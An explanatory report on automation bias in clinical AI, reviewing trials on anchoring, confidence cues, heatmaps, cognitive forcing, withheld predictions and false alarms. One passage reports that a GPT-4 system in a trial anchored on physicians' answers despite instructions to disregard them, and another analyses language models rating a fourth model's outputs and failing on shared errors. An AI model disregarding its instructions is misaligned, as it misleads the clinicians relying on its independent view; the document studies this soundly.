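MASAI counted cancers and did not measure what the radiologists paid attention to. It also changed both the number of readers and what they saw on the screen, so its results cannot separate the two effects. Radiologists may have looked less carefully at examinations with low scores while the software's marks more than made up for it, and the totals would look just as good. In that case, the programme would depend on the software staying as accurate as it was in the trial. After a faulty update or a change of mammography machine, most women would be protected only by a single, less attentive reader.

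A pilot study from the University of Nottingham, published in *Radiology* in July 2026, gives some reason to worry. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that ten readers interpreted mammograms unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool, while cameras tracked their eyes. The 60 cases in the analysis included 14 cancers that the tool had missed. On those, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% unaided and 39% with the tool. If software missed 10 of every 100 cancers, then at these rates unaided readers would find about seven of those ten, and readers using the tool would find about four.

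The readers' eye movements also changed slightly. On the cancers the tool had missed, they made 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47, and each fixation lasted 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. Such small changes seem unlikely to explain a drop of 32 percentage points. Perhaps the readers looked at many of the tumours and dismissed them because the tool had not marked them. If so, telling staff to look longer would not help much.

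False marks on healthy tissue did less harm. In cases with these marks, the readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39%, so they cleared more of these women with the tool than without it. The tool shows a suspicion score beside each mark, and a low score may have reassured the readers. The study had only ten readers, and its test set contained far more missed cancers than an ordinary week of screening would. It still provides better evidence about attention than MASAI, which provides none.

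### When the tool's opinion comes first

Anchoring is the tendency to give too much weight to the first information one receives. A person who sees the software's estimate before forming her own may adjust away from it, but not far enough.

The mammography experiment with made-up suggestions, described earlier, used this order. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) showed radiologists each image together with a suggested BI-RADS category, the standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were correct, which, as *Augmentation or erosion* explains, served to establish the system's credibility. When wrong suggestions followed, the moderately experienced radiologists' share of correct ratings fell from 81.3% to 24.8%, little better than the beginners' share. But beginners followed suggestions that were too alarming much more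 than very experienced radiologists did.

Like Qazi and colleagues' trial, that experiment had no unaided group, so some of the measured drop comes from the good advice improving performance. The Nottingham pilot had an unaided comparison and used a real product. Its loss of 32 points was still large, though roughly half of what Dratsch and colleagues found for beginners.

Experience helped more in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI falsely reported an aneurysm, inexperienced readers gave a rating of unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but only 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. With so few readers, chance could explain why experience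 protected readers fully here but only partly in mammography.

### Anchoring under the microscope

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) measured anchoring in 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years of experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Doctors need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too little tumour. Two weeks later, the experts assessed the same images again with an AI prediction on the screen. In both rounds, they had a limit of ten seconds per image for half of the images.

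The experts' estimates improved with the software's help. Their average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one. However, one common type of sequencing requires a level of 25%, and in 67 of the 560 aided estimates, the expert moved across that threshold to agree with the software. This corrected a mistake 29 times and spoiled a correct answer 38 times, or in about 7% of all aided estimates. An organisation that tested the tool only by its average error would miss that these changes did slightly more harm than good at a threshold that might affect treatment.

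A standard way to measure how far people move towards advice is

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If an expert first estimates 20%, the software estimates 40%, and she settles on 30%, the weight she gave the advice is 10/20, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved about 30% of the way towards advice on average, although moving halfway is generally reasonable if the advice is independent and well meant. A weight of 0.5 is therefore a fault only when the advice is bad. The experts still moved towards the software's estimate when it was worse than their own, though less far.

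In the researchers' statistical model, the expert's first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the software's prediction 0.44. The 0.44 probably overstates the software's influence. An expert who looks at an image again after two weeks will often correct some of her first error, which brings her closer to any accurate prediction, even one she hasn't seen. Some of the 38 spoiled answers may also be ordinary wavering, and a third round without AI would have shown how many.

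Time pressure made the experts rely more on the software, raising the weight they gave it from 0.41 to 0.48. They changed 19 correct answers to wrong ones both with and without the time limit, but the average error in those cases was 27.8 percentage points with the limit, compared with 19.4 without it. A ten-second countdown only roughly approximates the pressure of a long queue of specimens, so the effect in a real laboratory could be larger or smaller.

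Experts with more years in practice relied on the AI less, by about 0.06 for each step on a four-step scale of experience. Experts who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more, and the AI made experts more confident overall. Staff whose supervisor tells them to double-check whenever they feel unsure may therefore rarely check when the AI has misled them.

### When the person answers first

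Asking for the professional's opinion first should weaken anchoring on the tool, but it might also make people unwilling to change their minds. Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial of AI assistance*, found little sign of this unwillingness. Fifty American physicians watched a video of an actor describing chest discomfort after a walk and looked at a heart tracing. They then answered four multiple-choice questions. After each answer, they saw or requested advice from GPT-4 and could change what they had chosen.

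The patient in the video insists it is probably nothing. Only 12% of the physicians chose the correct first step, a full dose of aspirin and referral to the emergency department. Another 62% preferred a stress test within two or three days, and 26% would have seen the patient again in a week. After the advice, average scores over the four questions rose from 47% to 65% among physicians who saw a white man in the video, and from 63% to 80% among those who saw a Black woman.

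Because the advice was good, the trial shows that physicians will abandon a wrong answer, but not that they will keep a right one when the advice is wrong. It also had no group that reconsidered without advice. GPT-4 had an advantage, because it received a written summary that stated a subtle change on the heart tracing, which the physicians had to spot themselves. Goh and colleagues doubt that this mattered, because the patient's risk category was the same with or without the change. In a real clinic, though, somebody has to notice such a sign before a text-based tool can use it.

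The researchers also found that by May 2024, ChatGPT sometimes recommended the stress test for the same case. It would then have confirmed the mistake of a physician who had already chosen that test. Recording an opinion first gives no protection when the person and the tool make the same mistake.

### AI first against AI second

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared showing physicians an AI's answers before and after they gave their own. Seventy American physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases with a specially instructed version of GPT-4. One group entered each case and saw the AI's diagnoses and proposed next steps first. The other group answered first, using conventional resources such as PubMed, then pasted the case and their answers into the system and could revise. Both groups could see a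 table showing where physician and AI agreed and differed, with comments on each diagnosis, and could discuss it with the system.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Conventional resources only | 75% |
| AI second | 82% |
| AI first | 85% |

The AI alone had a median score of 89.5%. The 3-point difference between the two orders was not statistically significant, but the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points or more. The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that most affect a patient, with an interval from about 1 to 16.

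This can be consistent with the experiments on anchoring. The AI was considerably better than unaided physicians on these cases, so anything that drew physicians towards its answers would tend to raise their scores. If the tool were worse than its users, the same pull would lower them. In terms of the net-gain formula, the trial mostly measured the gain when the tool is right. Even so, when the AI came second, scores on diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 cases after the physician consulted it and rose in 52.

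The trial also found that the AI anchored on the physician's answers. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the AI answered second, and 3% when it answered first. Its instructions were to disregard the physician's answers, but it did not reliably do so. A physician may therefore take the AI's agreement as confirmation when it partly repeats her own view. This looks simple to fix. The software can analyse the case before it receives the physician's answers and hide the result until she has finished.

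### Putting two opinions side by side

Keeping a professional's judgment separate from the software's output is worthwhile because people and software may miss different things. Suppose a radiologist misses 20 of 100 injuries and the software misses 30. If their misses are unrelated, both miss only 6 (20% of 30). If she sees the output first and starts to miss half of the injuries the software hasn't marked, 15 get past both. The benefit also shrinks if the same injuries are hard for both to detect, and changing when she sees the output won't restore it.

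Everett and colleagues designed their table of agreements and disagreements to make use of such differences. An earlier trial with the same cases and ordinary GPT-4 had found no significant improvement over conventional resources, and they credit their design with the better result. But 32% of the participants in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in theirs, so familiarity may explain some of the better result. The trial also can't show what the table added, since both groups had access to it. The system left the table out in 10% of the AI-second cases. A third of the physicians in that group entered only what the procedure required and never discussed anything with the system, yet all of these physicians changed an answer.

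*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a stricter version used in the ScreenTrustCAD study, where two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score was above a set level, the case went to the consensus meeting even when neither radiologist had selected it. The researchers found this superior to conventional reading. The AI can only add cases, so it cannot cause the radiologists to look less carefully unless they relax because they know it is there. This arrangement saves the radiologists no reading and gives the meeting more cases to discuss.

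### Which arrangement for which task

Sorting suits work with many cases, few harms and one well-defined thing to look for, provided that missed harms come to light later, as interval cancers do. It is the only one of the four arrangements with good evidence that it saves a lot of staff time. A chest X-ray is a worse candidate than a mammogram because it can show dozens of different harms, and a low score for lung disease gives no information about the ribs. Whatever the task, it seems prudent to keep one human reader for the low-scoring cases, since MASAI provides no evidence about leaving them unread. As a check, a programme could also give one in twenty low-scoring mammograms a second reading without the AI's marks. This would add about 0.045 readings per woman, compared with the 0.9 that sorting saves.

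Showing the tool's suggestion first makes sense if the tool is clearly better than the staff at finding the harm in question and they can quickly see when it is wrong. This order was also faster in Everett and colleagues' trial, taking 631 seconds per case compared with 688. That difference could have been due to chance, but it grew to 92 seconds when the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the procedure. This order is wrong for beginners, because wrong suggestions swayed them most in all the imaging studies that compared levels of experience.

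When cases vary and the tool covers only some of the possible harms, the professional should usually answer before the tool does. Answering first adds 57 to 92 seconds per case, or 19 to 31 minutes a day for someone who sees 20 such cases. A shorter first answer might be enough, such as one line naming the most serious thing the case could be, but none of these trials tested that.

Discussion takes the most staff time per case of any arrangement, so it is best kept for disagreements. If a radiologist and the software disagree on 30 of 1,000 films, and two people spend five minutes discussing each of those, the discussions take five hours of staff time, compared with about 167 hours if they discussed every film.

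The timing is hardest to decide in emergency work. The case for showing the output first is strongest on a busy night shift, when a few minutes can matter, but the pathology experiment suggests that people also rely on the output most when they are in a hurry. A hospital could show the output first at night and have a second radiologist read the same films in the morning with the output hidden. This would require one extra reading per film, and it would come too late for an abused patient who had already gone home to the person who broke her ribs, unless someone phoned her.

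## Deciding what the tool shows

A radiologist who opens the 80-year-old woman's film might see only the words "probable pneumonia". The screen could also give a confidence figure, colour the part of the image that led to the answer, prompt the radiologist for her reasons, or withhold the answer. These designs are meant to help her accept the output when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. A display that only makes her trust the software more will raise both the gain and the loss in the net-gain formula.

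### A bare answer

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of clinicians using AI, each with at least 30 participants. Wrong AI advice lowered clinicians' performance in nine of the ten studies that tested it, and clinicians' prior attitudes to AI predicted how readily they accepted its advice in ten of eleven. Results on experience were less consistent, with AI helping experts and non-experts about equally in nine studies, non-experts more in six, and experts more in two.

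The wording of an answer can also affect how people respond to it. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, participants read summaries of eight calls to a fictitious crisis hotline and decided whether to send medical help or contact the police. They agreed with the AI more often when its output was an instruction than when it was a neutral description of the situation. A doctor would therefore probably find it easier to disagree with a tool that shows "opacity in the right lung" than with one that shows "start antibiotics". The instruction may still be better if the tool is usually right about treatment and a delay is dangerous.

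The review covers papers published up to May 2025, and only three of its studies used a large language model. Twelve used simulated AI whose advice the researchers controlled, and only two took place in real clinical settings.

### A confidence figure

A confidence figure is calibrated if it matches how often the tool is right, so that about 80 of every 100 answers marked "80%" are correct. Some scores work differently. In the experiment in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, clinicians saw a score from 0 to 100 for each of three diagnoses, including chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung condition. The researchers set the cut-off for COPD so that the model would flag 8% of patients, the share who had the disease in their data, and then rescaled the scores to put the cut-off at 50. A score of 60 meant that the patient was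 above the cut-off, not that the patient had a 60% chance of COPD. The researchers explained the cut-off to participants, but a busy user of a commercial product could easily misread such a number.

Even when a tool's confidence figures are calibrated, some of its high-confidence answers will be wrong. Suppose a tool gives 800 answers at 95% confidence and 200 at 70%. About 40 of the first group and 60 of the second will be wrong. A reviewer who checks only the second group can find at most 60 of the 100 errors, and the high confidence figure on the first group discourages her from looking for the other 40.

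There is little direct evidence on this from medicine. Jackson and colleagues found only two studies of certainty displays. In one, the display improved diagnosis overall, but clinicians did worse when it showed high certainty. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, another 2026 scoping review, is more encouraging. It lists confidence signals among the features that influenced whether clinicians relied on AI appropriately. Clinicians did so in 11 of its 57 studies, but three of those 11 also reported problems such as over-reliance, particularly when explanations seemed very reassuring or time was short.

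### Three models checking a fourth

A language model's stated confidence may be a poor guide to its accuracy, so a hospital could use other models to judge that accuracy instead. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint posted in June. Seventy-two physicians trained in AI worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

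The control group saw the recommendations alone. The other group also saw a two-part cue, which gave ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, to set expectations, and an accuracy rating for the particular case, with a traffic light. Reviewers scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. The group with the cue scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be slight or substantial.

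The 7.6 points are an average over all six cases. If the cue made no difference on the three sound recommendations, it added about 15 points on the three flawed ones. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by the same group, had found a 14-point gap between physicians who received a flawed set of advice and those who received an unaltered set. The cue might therefore recover about half of such a loss, although the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT.

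For each case, the researchers averaged the ratings of three language models from different families. If the models rate a recommendation at 90, 80 and 10 out of 100, the mean is 60, which might produce an amber light. Three ratings of 60 would produce the same light, so users couldn't tell from it that one model had rated the recommendation very low. Showing the lowest rating next to the mean would keep that warning visible.

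The larger risk is an error that the models share. If all three have learned the same outdated guideline, they may rate a wrong recommendation at 90, 85 and 95, and the physician will see a green light for it. If each model independently approved one wrong recommendation in five, all three would approve only 0.8% of them (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). But if one wrong recommendation in ten contains an error that none of the three can detect, all three will approve at least 10%. The green light may then make things worse, because it looks like confirmation from three independent sources.

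The trial probably makes the cue look better than it would be in practice, because the researchers planted the errors. Another model can often spot a planted error by working out the right answer. When ChatGPT makes a mistake of its own, the case may well be hard for the other models too. A hospital could check this by collecting real mistakes its tool has made and counting how many get a green light.

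The trial also tested both parts of the cue together, so it can't show whether the benchmark figure helped. A hospital that wants to display an accuracy figure should use one based on its own patients, since benchmark cases may be easier or more neatly written up.

### An explanation

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested the common expectation that an explanation will expose a bad answer. They used an older kind of image software and recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or COPD was causing each patient's acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs can't keep up with the body's needs. They judged two cases without AI and six with it. The model was reasonably accurate in three of those six, and the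 researchers had deliberately biased it in the other three.

About half the participants also saw a heatmap, which colours the parts of the chest X-ray that most influenced the model. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over, with an explanation that highlighted features such as low bone density. Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) describes another model, which was biased towards diagnosing heart failure in overweight people and whose explanation highlighted body fat.

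Without AI, participants were right 73.0% of the time. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Without heatmap | With heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The heatmap reduced the harm from the biased model by 2.3 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so it may have made no difference to the harm or even increased it. If the table's figures are used as the gain and loss in the net-gain formula, the heatmap would lower the break-even share of right outputs from 80% to 67%. That would be useful, but the intervals are too wide for the result to be reliable. The calculation also assumes that the standard model is always right and the biased one always wrong, which is only roughly true.

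In MDedge's *Systemic Bias in AI Models May Undermine Diagnostic Accuracy*, Jabbour said the team had meant the bad explanations to be obvious, with the model focused entirely on irrelevant parts of the X-ray. They had expected participants to notice and stop relying on the model. Participants may have failed to do so because they did not know what to look for. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that 66.7% of them were unaware that AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics. The trial was an online survey, and its participants were younger than average for their professions.

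If such a model examined the 80-year-old woman's film, it would report pneumonia because of her age, and the heatmap might highlight her bones. A radiologist who understood the map would discard the score and might happen to look more closely at her ribs. One who only glanced at the map might just see that the software had found something.

### When explanations help

*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five experiments, with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task alone. This fits Lyell and Coiera's finding about the effort of checking. A heatmap shows the radiologist where to look, but she still has to read that part of the image. An alert that reads "dose too high, see kidney test of 3 March" gives a doctor a fact she can check in seconds. The effort of checking can't be the whole explanation, though, because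 a heatmap centred on bone should have been quick to reject as evidence of pneumonia.

Research since the 2023 trial has not settled whether explanations improve decisions. Of the 13 studies in Jackson and colleagues' review that measured this, five found that explanations improved performance, six found no effect and two found that they worsened it. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong answers. In two others, clinicians trusted the AI less when it explained wrong advice, which is what a buyer would want. Explanations about the particular patient worked better than general descriptions of the model.

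The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with its prediction and 88.5% with both the prediction and a visual explanation. The gain from adding the explanation was not statistically significant. The stages always came in the same order, so practice might account for some of the improvement.

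Clinicians do not all want explanations for the same tasks. In interviews for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, a paediatric nurse saw less need for a complex explanation when software suggests which bed to use than when it helps diagnose possible pneumonia. A senior nurse thought junior staff needed explanations most. In one of the two certainty studies in Jackson and colleagues' review, however, explanations of low-certainty advice helped experts but not non-experts. Perhaps junior staff learn more from an explanation but are less able to tell when it is bad. A hospital that introduces explanations for training should therefore include some wrong ones and discuss them afterwards.

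### A required pause or a written reason

Cognitive forcing interrupts people before they accept an answer automatically. The software might hold back its suggestion for a while, or require the user to commit to a judgement first. The idea came from fields such as medicine and aviation. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) gives as examples checklists, "diagnostic time-outs" and having to name an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

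In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested cognitive forcing, which interrupts people as they use AI advice. They reasoned that people rarely analyse each recommendation and its explanation, and instead form a general habit of following or ignoring the AI. An explanation does little for someone who never reads it, but an interruption might make them think about the case. The experiment had 200 participants from an online crowdworking platform, according to *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* in Communications of the ACM. Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance significantly more than explanations did.

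It also made the system less popular. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* reports that users often found the most effective designs frustrating, complex or cumbersome. This is unsurprising, because these designs work by requiring mental effort. Communications of the ACM describes an analysis of more than 100 studies which found that people prefer to avoid such effort across a wide range of tasks. An organisation that pilots several versions and picks the one staff like best may therefore reject the one that catches the most errors.

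Buçinca and colleagues found that forcing mainly helped people with a high "need for cognition", who enjoy effortful thinking. *AI Watchdog*, a later study in psychiatry, reports that three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations when 373 people judged the risk of violence, particularly among those low in need for cognition. The pause may therefore help least the people most likely to accept a wrong answer without thinking.

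Newer experiments suggest that the kind of interruption matters. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025), 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 others corrected short texts. Giving them part of an explanation reduced over-reliance on bad suggestions. *AI Watchdog*, apparently summarising the same work, reports that a partial solution was less effective than a complete one. People can easily check these answers once they see the full solution, so hiding part of it may remove the most useful evidence.

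Making people ask for the AI's advice did not significantly change overall performance in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, a 2026 study of deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Participants who asked followed the advice, right or wrong, more often than participants who saw it automatically, presumably because they asked when they were unsure and so were ready to be persuaded. Those who did not ask avoided some of the AI's mistakes but missed its correct answers. By contrast, *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, an experiment with 240 trainee teachers, supports having people record their own judgement before they see the AI's recommendation.

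Requiring a written reason is another kind of forcing. If people must give reasons only when they override the tool, agreeing with it is easier. An organisation that needs reasons should therefore also ask for them when people accept the tool's output, at least in a sample of cases. It should expect people to paste in the same phrase once the reason box appears a hundred times a day.

Limiting interruptions to doubtful cases saves time and probably keeps them effective for longer. Suppose an official handles 100 cases a day, the tool is wrong on five, and a 20-second pause leads her to catch one in five of the errors she would otherwise accept. Pausing on every case takes 33 minutes and catches one error on average. If a confidence signal can pick out 20 cases that contain four of the five errors, pausing only on those takes under seven minutes and catches 0.8 errors on average, or about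 eight minutes per error caught instead of 33. This approach depends on how well the signal finds mistakes, because the fifth error gets no pause.

### No answer at all

A tool that can detect when its output is likely to be wrong could also withhold that output and leave the case to the person. This is called selective prediction. Researchers have mostly evaluated it in simulations. They measure how well people do alone and how well the AI does alone, then assume that when the AI withholds its answer, people do as well as they would if there were no AI.

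Jabbour's group tested that assumption in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. They recruited 259 clinicians from hospitals in nine US states and gave each nine written cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure. The cases included X-rays and test results. For each patient, the clinicians decided whether to give antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for COPD. A patient could need any combination of these treatments, or none.

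All the clinicians did the first three cases without AI. For the other six, 125 clinicians saw a score for each of the three conditions, while 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of some scores. Three of the six cases included at least one prediction that the researchers had classed as potentially harmful. Before continuing, clinicians in the second group had to confirm that the message could mean either that the model had predicted the condition or that it had predicted its absence.

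The results below cover only the conditions that the model got wrong and a few correct predictions that the researchers withheld on purpose. A false negative here is a failure to treat a condition the patient had, and a false positive is treatment for one the patient did not have. Brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

| | No AI | Wrong output shown | Output withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment accuracy | 62% (47–75) | 50% (36–65) | 55% (40–69) |
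| False negatives | 31% (22–42) | 41% (31–53) | 42% (31–53) |
| False positives | 40% (18–67) | 55% (28–79) | 41% (19–68) |

Showing clinicians the wrong output led to a 12-point drop, and withholding it recovered five of those points. The remaining seven-point gap was not statistically significant. Unnecessary treatment fell almost to its level without AI, but missed treatment stayed as high as when clinicians saw the wrong output. Of every 100 conditions that needed treatment, clinicians missed 31 without AI and 42 when the wrong output was withheld, a statistically significant increase.

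Judged by accuracy, withholding partly worked in this trial, but it did not reduce untreated pneumonia. The researchers point out that undertreatment may be the more harmful mistake for these patients.

The earlier net-gain example shows how much a simulation could exaggerate the benefit. With a tool that is right 90% of the time, a gain of 4 points when it is right and a loss of 12 when it is wrong, the net gain was 2.4 points. If the tool could hide all of its wrong outputs and no others, and people then performed as if there were no AI, the net gain would be 3.6 points. If they instead lost seven points, as in the trial's estimate, it would be 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 7, or 2.9 points. Hiding the wrong outputs would then add 0.5 points, less than half of the expected 1.2.

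### Why "the model defers to you" is not neutral

Clinicians learn from the message that the software assessed the patient and withheld an answer. They may infer that the condition is absent, even after confirming that the message doesn't mean this. They might also reason that the software would have reported an obvious pneumonia, so this one can't be obvious.

The other scores on the screen may also matter. Suppose a breathless patient has a high score for heart failure and a low one for COPD, and the model defers on pneumonia. Heart failure already explains the breathlessness, so the clinician may not go on to consider pneumonia. The researchers suggest that the conditions on display come to mind more easily and therefore seem more likely. They contrast their result with an earlier study of a conservation task, where people saw either the AI's whole prediction or none of it, and deferring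 did reduce the harm from wrong predictions. Clinicians also rated cases as slightly harder when the model deferred (1.27 on a four-point scale) than when they had no AI (1.17).

These explanations are still guesses, and the trial has other limits. The clinicians answered an online survey, where a mistake would hurt nobody. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could have affected the later ones. But tiredness alone would not easily explain why missed treatment rose while unnecessary treatment returned to its earlier level. The researchers registered diagnostic accuracy as their main measure, but the paper puts treatment accuracy first, though it reports similar trends for both.

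The trial differs most from practice in how the researchers chose which predictions to hide. They used the known diagnoses to find the wrong predictions, then added a few correct ones, which made up about 11% of those hidden. A real tool has to estimate which of its predictions are wrong, so it will show some wrong ones and hide more correct ones that would have helped the clinician. The trial therefore tests how people respond to withholding under favourable conditions, and a commercial product could do worse.

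Experience with such tools may reduce the problem. False negatives rose by 13 points among the 181 clinicians who had not used decision support in their practice, compared with two points among the 78 who had. But this comparison was exploratory and had no significance test, and the experienced group contained more men, older people and physicians. The difference is a reason to try training, but hospitals shouldn't assume that the extra misses will disappear as staff get used to the tool.

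A hospital that wants to use selective prediction could hide all the scores for a patient whenever one is doubtful, so that the visible scores don't distract the clinician from the missing one. It could also ask the clinician to judge the withheld condition before revealing the other scores. The trial tested neither design. Whichever design it chooses, the hospital should count missed harms separately for cases where the tool gives no answer.

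A similar problem could arise with harms that the tool never looks for. For the woman with the broken ribs, the screen could list "bones: not assessed" below the finding of pneumonia. This would be more honest than leaving the ribs out, and it might remind the radiologist to check them. But the line may not be enough, because the clinicians in the trial had read that the decision was theirs and still missed more. Before relying on the line, the hospital should test whether it helps radiologists find fractures on past films.

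## Setting alarms and allowing for silence

When software runs in the background and raises an alarm only if it finds a problem, the professional does most of her work without seeing any output that could anchor her judgment. But this setup protects people only if staff respond to the correct alarms, which may be a small minority of all alarms, and keep looking for harm when there is no alarm.

### Why most alarms about rare harms are false

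Suppose a department handles 10,000 cases, of which 100 (1%) are harmful, and its software has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. The software flags 90 of the 100 harmful cases, but it also flags 5% of the 9,900 harmless ones, which makes 495 false alarms. Only 90 of the 585 alarms, about 15%, are correct. Most alarms are false, even though the software flags few harmless cases in percentage terms, because harmless cases outnumber harmful ones 99 to 1.

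The same software does better where the harm is common and worse where it is rarer still.

| Share of cases with a harm | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 9 | about 500 | 2% |

The last column is the positive predictive value. A vendor can't state it for a buyer without knowing how common the harm is among that buyer's cases, so a figure from a specialist hospital may be far too high for a general clinic.

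Whether these alarms help depends on how staff respond to them. Suppose that staff catch 70 of the 100 harms without the tool, and that with it they catch only 3 of the 10 harms it doesn't flag. If they act on 95% of the true alarms, they catch 85.5 of the 90 flagged harms, for a total of 88.5. If false alarms have worn them down until they act on only 70%, they catch 63 of the flagged harms, for a total of 66, which is four fewer than without the tool. With these figures, the tool helps only if staff act on more than about 74% of the true alarms.

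A less sensitive setting can therefore protect more people. Suppose a stricter threshold lowers sensitivity to 80% and raises specificity to 99%. Staff see 179 alarms instead of 585, and 45% of the 179 are true. If staff act on 95% of the true alarms, they catch 76 flagged harms and 6 of the 20 unflagged ones, or 82 in all. The looser setting catches more harms only if staff act on more than 88% of its true alarms while sorting through 495 false ones.

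### Sepsis warnings

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and many hospitals use software to warn of it because early treatment saves lives. The best-known product in the United States is the Epic Sepsis Model. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that, in an independent check, the model's first version detected 33% of sepsis cases and only 12% of its alerts were correct.

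The second version separates patients with and without sepsis fairly well, but most of its alerts are still false. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems and found a high alert burden and performance that varied a lot between institutions. The paper recommends that hospitals test the model on their own patients and silence some of the alerts.

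*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that 14.5% of alerts from the second version were right when counted by hospital stay, almost the same as in the worked example. But the software recalculates its score throughout a stay, and when the researchers counted each prediction separately, only about 4% of alerts were right, or roughly 24 false alerts for every true one. The second count is closer to what a nurse experiences, so a buyer should ask which one a vendor is quoting.

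Sepsis warnings can still be worth having. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a cluster-randomised trial in Thailand in which 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour, compared with about 60% under standard care. The evidence that alerts save lives is weaker. A large American study found an 18.7% relative reduction in mortality among patients whose alerts staff confirmed within three hours. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* points out that staff may respond faster when patients are obviously ill or a shift is well staffed, and either could affect survival. A before-and-after study found a similar fall of 17%, but it was not randomised either.

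### Drug alerts that doctors override

Prescribing software has produced false alarms for decades, so it offers the most evidence about how they affect people. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, gathered 44 studies of drug-interaction warnings. Clinicians overrode 79.8% of the warnings on average. *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research* reports a higher rate for medication alerts of all kinds in one record system, where staff saw 850,672 alerts in 2023 and overrode 98% of them.

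Staff with a high override rate may still be paying attention. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, reviewers judged only 28 of 382 drug alerts clinically relevant, so a doctor who dismissed the other 354 would have been right. The sample came from drugs whose alerts doctors often override, which makes alerts look worse than they are on average. An older study of primary care, *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, examined 496 overrides by the clinicians who overrode most often and judged 68% appropriate. The rest exposed patients to dangers such as sharp falls in blood pressure.

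O'Sullivan and colleagues found that the share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% in one study to over 90% in another, so an organisation has to review a sample of the actual cases. The reasons doctors enter help little with this, since the most common are phrases like "Will monitor".

The benefit to patients is also unclear. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) reviewed eight studies with 43,413 patients. The alerts modestly changed what doctors prescribed but did not significantly reduce the harmful interactions they targeted (odds ratio 0.86, 95% interval 0.56 to 1.34). With the alerts, 0.14% of patients died, compared with 0.07% without them, but so few died that the difference could easily be chance.

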